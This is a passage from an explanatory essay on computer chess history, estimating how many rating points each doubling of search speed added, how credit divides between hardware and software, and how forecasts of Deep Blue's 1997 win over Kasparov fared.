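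A ply in Fritz 6 is not equivalent to a ply in Belle, because Fritz cut some lines short and extended others. Its nominal depth was only a label for a certain amount of selective search. Later programs took this much further. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz estimated that a ply in a modern program adds only about 50 points and often takes less than a doubling of time. Because points per ply don't carry over from one generation of programs to the next, points per doubling of speed are a better basis for comparison. Hyatt put the modern figure at 50 to 70 points per doubling, a little lower than thirty years earlier and still falling as speed rises.

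A self-play test of Houdini 3, a program from around 2013, shows the same decline when search is measured in positions per move instead of plies. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move gained 303 points, doubling from 256,000 to 512,000 gained 134, and doubling from two million to four million gained 79. For this program, Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling was about right at a million positions per move, too low below that and too high above it.

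In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often an extra ply changed its choice of move. The rate stayed at about 15 to 17% between 9 and 14 plies. This seems to count against diminishing returns from deeper search, but a new choice may be only slightly better than the old one, so the gain in strength could still shrink with depth.

### Why self-play may exaggerate the gain

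Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function, so neither can exploit the other's misjudgement of a pawn structure. Only search depth separates them, and the deeper copy can anticipate nearly everything its opponent plans. A human opponent has other strengths, such as long-term planning. Chess 4.7 would still have missed most of Levy's slow plans if it had searched one ply deeper.

The only direct measurement of how much self-play inflates rating differences comes from much later programs. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) compared two figures for Stockfish's progress from version 3 to version 13. In the developers' own matches between versions, the newer one was 631 points stronger. On a rating list where many different programs play each other, the difference was 379 points, or 40% less. This shows that self-play can inflate a difference by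 hundreds of points, but the 40% can't simply be applied to Belle's matches, because the Stockfish versions differed in software, not speed, and all the opponents were machines.

### Comparisons across machines

Another way to estimate the value of speed is to go back to Newborn's method, with more programs and a longer period. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this with programs from 1957 to 2019. (Neil Thompson, who led the study, is not Belle's Ken Thompson.) They took ratings from games against people up to 2006 and from computer championships after that. For the 31 programs with usable figures, the best-fitting line was

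rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and speed accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The fitted line matches the machines of the 1980s fairly well. It predicts 2337 for Belle, which was actually rated about 2250, and 2500 for Deep Thought, which was rated 2552. But it predicts only 2307 for HiTech, slightly below its prediction for Belle, although HiTech passed 2400. Programs typically fall within 180 points of the line, and a difference of 180 points is about the effect of a fivefold change in speed.

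The table below puts the main estimates on one scale, again assuming that each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work. The last row is a figure that the team behind Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, used to plan its hardware.

| Estimate | Per doubling | Per ply | Per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's rule | 100 | 246 | 332 |
| Belle self-play, 1983 | 88 | 217 | 293 |
| HiTech self-play, 1990 | 79 | 195 | 263 |
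| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | 73 | 179 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team | 60 | 148 | 200 |

Thompson and colleagues attribute only the remaining 12% of the variation to other causes, such as better algorithms. The regression can't support that division, because software improved over the same years as hardware. In their data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in speed, which rose tenfold about every seven years. Suppose better software had added 17 points a year regardless of speed. That would make about 120 points in seven years, and nearly all of them would appear in the regression as an effect of hardware. A tenfold increase in speed would then really have added about half the estimated 242 points.

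They respond that the causal evidence comes from engineering practice, not the statistics. Engineers in computing fields routinely test whether more computing improves results before they pay for it, and the owners of these systems spent heavily because of such tests. This is a good argument that speed helps, and the self-play matches support it, but it doesn't establish that speed accounts for all 242 points.

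They also ran a stricter check of whether changes in speed from one observation to the next go with changes in rating, which removes the shared upward trend. The estimate dropped to 93 points per tenfold increase in speed, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 200, and speed explained only 3% of the variation. They point out that this test detects only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The result doesn't confirm the figure of 242 and isn't reliable enough to replace it.

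### Dividing the credit with software

Levy and Newborn argued in 1991 that each extra ply of search gained from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 had raised the best programs' ratings by 200 points. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, objected that this would imply roughly no software progress in those eleven years. HiTech supports the objection, since it improved on unchanged hardware and overtook Belle, which was slightly faster.

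Grace estimated that chess programs had improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for about half of the gain. The evidence for the split was noisy. Better software made Rybka 4.1 about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, on equal hardware. Programs on a Swedish rating list gained an average of 120 points in 2008 when they moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores.

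A cleaner method is to run new programs at the speed of old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8 by limiting the number of positions it could search, and calibrated the results against older programs. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish would play at about 2850, Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to reach that level in 1997. Stockfish examines only a few thousand positions a second on a 486, about as many as Chess 4.7 did in 1978, so software accounts for very roughly 700 points at similar speed. Hippke calculated the 486 result without running Stockfish on one, and gave the program more memory than such a machine would have had, so the figure somewhat overstates software's contribution.

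The reverse experiment, an old program on a new computer, proved harder. Hippke first matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish 14 on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was clearly huge, but the match could not measure it. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors had become about eight times faster in those years. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to equal Stockfish 13, and an eightfold increase gained it 189 points, or 63 per doubling.

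Hippke compared these 189 points with the gaps of 379 and 631 between the two versions and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. But those gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure software alone. The full improvement, from the old program on the old computer to the new program on the new one, also includes the hardware gain. If the two gains simply add, hardware's share is 23 to 33%. Hippke tested only fast games, with about 100 in a typical match, so even this range is approximate.

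The answer also depends on the level of play. One reading of Hippke's curves is that modern software could have matched the world computer champion of 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing, while the cost of computing has fallen more than a thousandfold since then. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But the 1995 program would have needed an impractical amount of speed to reach the level of 2015, because each further doubling gained it less, so software looks decisive at that level. A contributor to a 2025 forum thread, *The future of computer chess*, similarly claimed that a recent Stockfish without a neural network easily beats Fruit 2.1, a program from 2005, with a thousandth of its thinking time.

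Software and hardware gains are also hard to separate because some software improvements only help on fast machines. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on the slowest computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in AI training. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the remaining gain depended on scale.

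The ratings of the brute-force machines set a rough upper limit on how much playing strength speed added. Deep Thought examined about 208 times as many positions per second as Chess 4.7, which is 7.7 doublings. Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling predicts a gain of 770 points, but the actual gain was about 380, from roughly 2170 to 2552, or 50 points per doubling. If Chess 4.7's true strength was only 2000, at the bottom of the expert class, the gain rises to 72 points per doubling. Speed alone probably added less than either figure, because both include the effects of everything else that changed between the two machines, including singular extensions and a much richer evaluation function.

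## Forecasts of computer chess and how they fared

Several programmers used the relation between speed and playing strength to predict when a computer would defeat the human world champion. Other forecasters relied on their own judgment of chess or computing. The defeat came in May 1997, when Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a match at tournament pace.

### Expert judgment

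The best-known early forecast was much too optimistic. In a 1957 speech, published the next year, the artificial-intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane point out in *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995) that computers were still playing like beginners in 1966. Simon had no record of results to extrapolate from, because the first programs to play complete games were just appearing.

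Later forecasts, by contrast, often underestimated computers. In 1973, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, David Levy doubted that any program would become an international master before 2000 and wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". In 1976 the psychologist Eliot Hearst, himself a strong player, wrote that a current program could beat a master only if the master made a freak blunder, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously". Two years later Chess 4.7 beat Levy in a serious match game. Hearst was describing the programs of 1976, so this doesn't strictly refute his claim, but the claim was soon out of date.

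At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Hsu and colleagues, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Two grandmasters lost to computers later that year. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, had predicted more accurately that a computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament within ten years. He had noticed that programs were already beating grandmasters at blitz.

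Groups of experts disagreed widely about when a program would become world champion. At a North American championship in the early 1980s, Monroe Newborn thought it could happen within five years, the tournament director Michael Valvo said ten, and Ken Thompson said more than twenty. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, said fifteen, which was almost exactly right. At a 1984 conference panel, Newborn again said five years. Robert Hyatt and Tony Scherzer expected it around the end of the century, Thompson said "eventually", and Tony Marsland said perhaps "never". According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the panel could not agree whether it would ever happen.

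A larger poll followed at the 1989 world computer championship, where 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated the year a computer would defeat the world champion. The median was about 2000, according to the forum thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). Feng-hsiung Hsu said 1994, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014.

By 1993 Hyatt had moved his own estimate to between 2010 and 2020 because of a problem he had struggled with in Cray Blitz. The program could not search deep enough to tell whether a passed pawn with no friendly pawns beside it would win or lose the game. Hyatt also doubted that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies, and concluded that the champion was safe. He was right about the depth, since its basic search reached about 12 plies in 1997, but Deep Blue beat the champion that year.

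Some of the disagreement in the thread came from whether the question meant winning a single game or a match. One contributor expected a computer to beat the champion in a single game in 1996 but in a match only in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match.

### Extending the trend

In 1986 Levy published a paper called *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* That year he also extended the 1967–1985 trend in programs' ratings and found that it reached world-champion level in 1994, which was three years too early. His answer to the 1989 poll was seventeen years too late.

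In a 2005 oral history, Thompson recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that world-class play would require a search depth of 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched about eight. If each additional ply takes six times the work, searching four more requires 6⁴, or about 1,300, times Belle's speed, which comes to 207 million positions a second. Deep Blue reached about 12 plies at 200 million positions a second, very close to that figure, although Thompson was recalling his estimate eight years after Deep Blue's win.

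Thompson had been less confident at the time. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a post on an early computer network, cites him for the view that brute force might have hit a "brick wall". Belle's self-play results also suggested that searching deeper would bring smaller gains. But HiTech and Deep Thought then played well above the level those results predicted for their speeds. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane offer several possible reasons: Belle's design may not have suited higher speeds, the later machines searched more selectively, and deep search may need different chess knowledge. By May 1990 Thompson considered the defeat of the world champion "in sight".

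| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted year | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | 1967 | Judgment | 30 years early |
| Newborn | 1984 | 1989 | Judgment | 8 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | 1994 | Trend in ratings | 3 years early |
| Median of 43 people | 1989 | About 2000 | Mostly judgment | 3 years late |
| Levy | 1989 | 2014 | Judgment | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | Speed | 5 years early |
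| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | A known weakness | 13–23 years late |

Levy's trend line was no more accurate than the poll's median, so extrapolation did not clearly beat the combined judgment of a large group. Both were more accurate than most individual forecasts. Differences of a year or two mean little, because the date depended on when someone arranged a match and on the result of six games.

### The 1990 forecast

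Deep Thought's designers made the most detailed forecast based on speed. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and its successor was to examine about a billion, using 1,000 copies of a new chip. Hsu and colleagues valued each extra ply at about 200 rating points. With a sixfold cost per ply, the planned speed would add

log₆(1,000,000,000 / 750,000) ≈ 4 plies, or 4 × 200 = 800 points

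The forecast was that a thousandfold increase in speed would raise Deep Thought's rating from about 2600 to 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the forecast assumed a gain of about 80 points per doubling.

A 500-point rating lead implies an expected score of 95%, but the designers claimed only that speed alone would allow "a serious challenge" to the champion. They expected other improvements to bring victory, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov accepted that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but added, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

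Hsu had designed Deep Thought's move generator in about six months. The chip for its successor, Deep Blue, took more than three years because it also had to evaluate positions and control the search. In his 1996 magazine article *The Last Human Champion?*, Chabris considers the original schedule too ambitious for a team of three. The design went to the manufacturer in July 1995, but a serious bug in the first batch forced the team to make a second version. In February 1996, Deep Blue examined about 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2.

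The 1997 machine was also slower than planned. In 1995 the team still expected it to have 1,024 chips and to use about 30% of their combined speed. The finished machine had 480 chips and used about 20%, so it searched 200 million positions a second. That was 267 times Deep Thought's speed, or 8.1 doublings. At 80 rating points per doubling, this speedup should have added about 645 points instead of 800.

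**The points per doubling.** US and international ratings differ slightly, so the comparison is easiest in points above or below Kasparov.

| Machine | Rating relative to Kasparov |
|---|---|
| Deep Thought, as rated in the 1990 forecast | −300 |
| Successor, as forecast in 1990 | +500 |
| The same forecast at Deep Blue's actual speed | +345 |
| Deep Blue, from its score in 1997 | +58 |

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. With so few games, the 95% interval for its strength runs very roughly from 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above. Regan used a later program, Rybka 3, to judge the quality of Deep Blue's moves, and estimated its rating at 2850, give or take 190. Kasparov's international rating was about 2800, so the two estimates agree, and both are far below 3400. But Regan's method can't separate the two versions of Deep Blue, since it gives 2915 for the machine that lost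 in 1996. Regan also warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka, so it may overrate a computer.

A rise from 300 points below Kasparov to 58 above is a gain of 358 points in 8.1 doublings of speed, or 44 points per doubling. Given the uncertainty in the match result alone, the gain per doubling could be anywhere from about 20 to 76 points. It also includes the effect of the chess knowledge that the team added along with the speed.

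The 1990 rate may still have been about right against opponents who had not prepared for the machine. In 1995, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane recalculated to account for preparation. They put Kasparov 350 points ahead of Deep Thought in 1989 and added 200 because he had studied the machine's games. At 200 points per ply, closing a gap of 550 takes nearly three plies, which require 6³ × 700,000, or about 150 million positions a second. They gave this as the minimum speed needed to equal Kasparov. Deep Blue lost to him at 100 million positions a second and later won narrowly at 200 million.

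The forecast was excellent, but its 200-point allowance was a guess, and it left out the gains from better chess knowledge. The 1997 result fits either a smaller gain per doubling or a penalty for facing a prepared opponent. Kasparov's argument from preparation was therefore reasonable, even though he lost to a machine running at a fifth of the speed he had dismissed.

The forecast was five years off mostly because of the schedule. The designers had forecast a gain of 800 rating points and needed only 300 to catch Kasparov. Even at 44 points per doubling of speed, a machine searching a billion positions a second would have been rated about 160 points above him. But this estimate assumes that the chess knowledge the team added by 1997 would have been ready in 1992.

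Hans Berliner's group reached the opposite conclusion in 1990, that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. Regan places the outcome between the two projections. Deep Blue did not really test the group's forecast, because its designers increased both search depth and knowledge.

### Speed, knowledge and the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually work best, by a large margin. One of its main examples is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. In a passage that Nielsen quotes in a reply, the essay claims that building in human knowledge eventually stops producing gains and even holds back progress, and that breakthroughs then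 come from scaling up search and learning.

The switch to full-width search in 1973 fits this account well. Deep Blue fits it less well, because it contained so much chess knowledge. The evaluation function filled two-thirds of the chip described in 1995, while the search controller took up about 5%. IBM also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to help improve the machine's play. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains that further software work could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead. At the 1990 forecast's rate of 80 points per doubling of speed, the extra speed would have added 80 to 160 points.

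Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, notes that readers must look further into Sutton's essay to learn what he is comparing the methods he favors with. The comparison matters in chess because Deep Blue is strong evidence for fast search over programs that tried to choose moves as people do, but weak evidence that chess knowledge was unimportant. Kasparov never played an equally fast machine with a simple evaluation function.

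The relative contributions of more computing and better algorithms can also change over time. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits recent gains in AI models mainly to algorithms, while calling computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with Sutton's argument if the better algorithms are general ones that make more use of computation, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that faster hardware alone drives progress.

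Others point to Deep Thought's singular extensions and tuned evaluation as evidence that speed was not enough. The team concluded from Deep Thought's successor, Deep Thought 2, that a machine should search more selectively as it searches deeper. But selective programs had done poorly on the slower computers of Belle's time, so selective search may have needed fast hardware to work well. The tuning is even weaker evidence, because it only brought Deep Thought's evaluation up to the level of its academic rivals'.

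The Deep Blue team thought speed was necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describes Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where an opponent can learn its weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games and then lost the last two. For the rematch, the team made the evaluation weights adjustable and changed them between games.

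Those changes may have helped, but we can't tell from the matches how much. Deep Blue's speed also doubled between 1996 and 1997, and a 1½-point difference between two six-game matches could easily be chance. The claim that speed was necessary holds only for the software of the time. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about an eighth of Belle's speed. Regan rates its moves at 2905, give or take 165, although its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov.

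### Ratings and win rates

Progress in chess looks different depending on whether one measures it by ratings or by results against people. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain the difference by treating the Elo rating as the logarithm of an underlying strength. If two players have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first player's expected score is

*s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

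At 60 rating points per doubling of speed, strength grows roughly as the square root of speed. The formula sets no upper limit on strength, though the expected score can never exceed 100%.

If each doubling of speed adds 60 rating points, a machine 1,000 times faster than another stays about 600 points ahead, however strong both become. Once the slower machine is 600 points above the best human, it scores 97% against that person, and the faster one scores 99.9%. The extra speed then makes almost no difference against people, though it still gives a 600-point advantage against other machines. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, although chess programs may continue to improve for a long time.

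Draws may limit how far chess ratings can rise. Regan points out that if a program can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated far above it. If today's best program could draw half its games against a perfect player, it would score at least 25%, and the perfect player would be rated at most about 190 points higher.

Win rates against a champion also give poor early warning that machines are catching up. Between 1978 and 1990, the best machine's rating rose by about 380 points, but its expected score against a champion rated 2900 on the US scale rose only from about 1.5% (Chess 4.7) to about 12% (Deep Thought). A further rating gain of similar size took Deep Blue to 58% against Kasparov.
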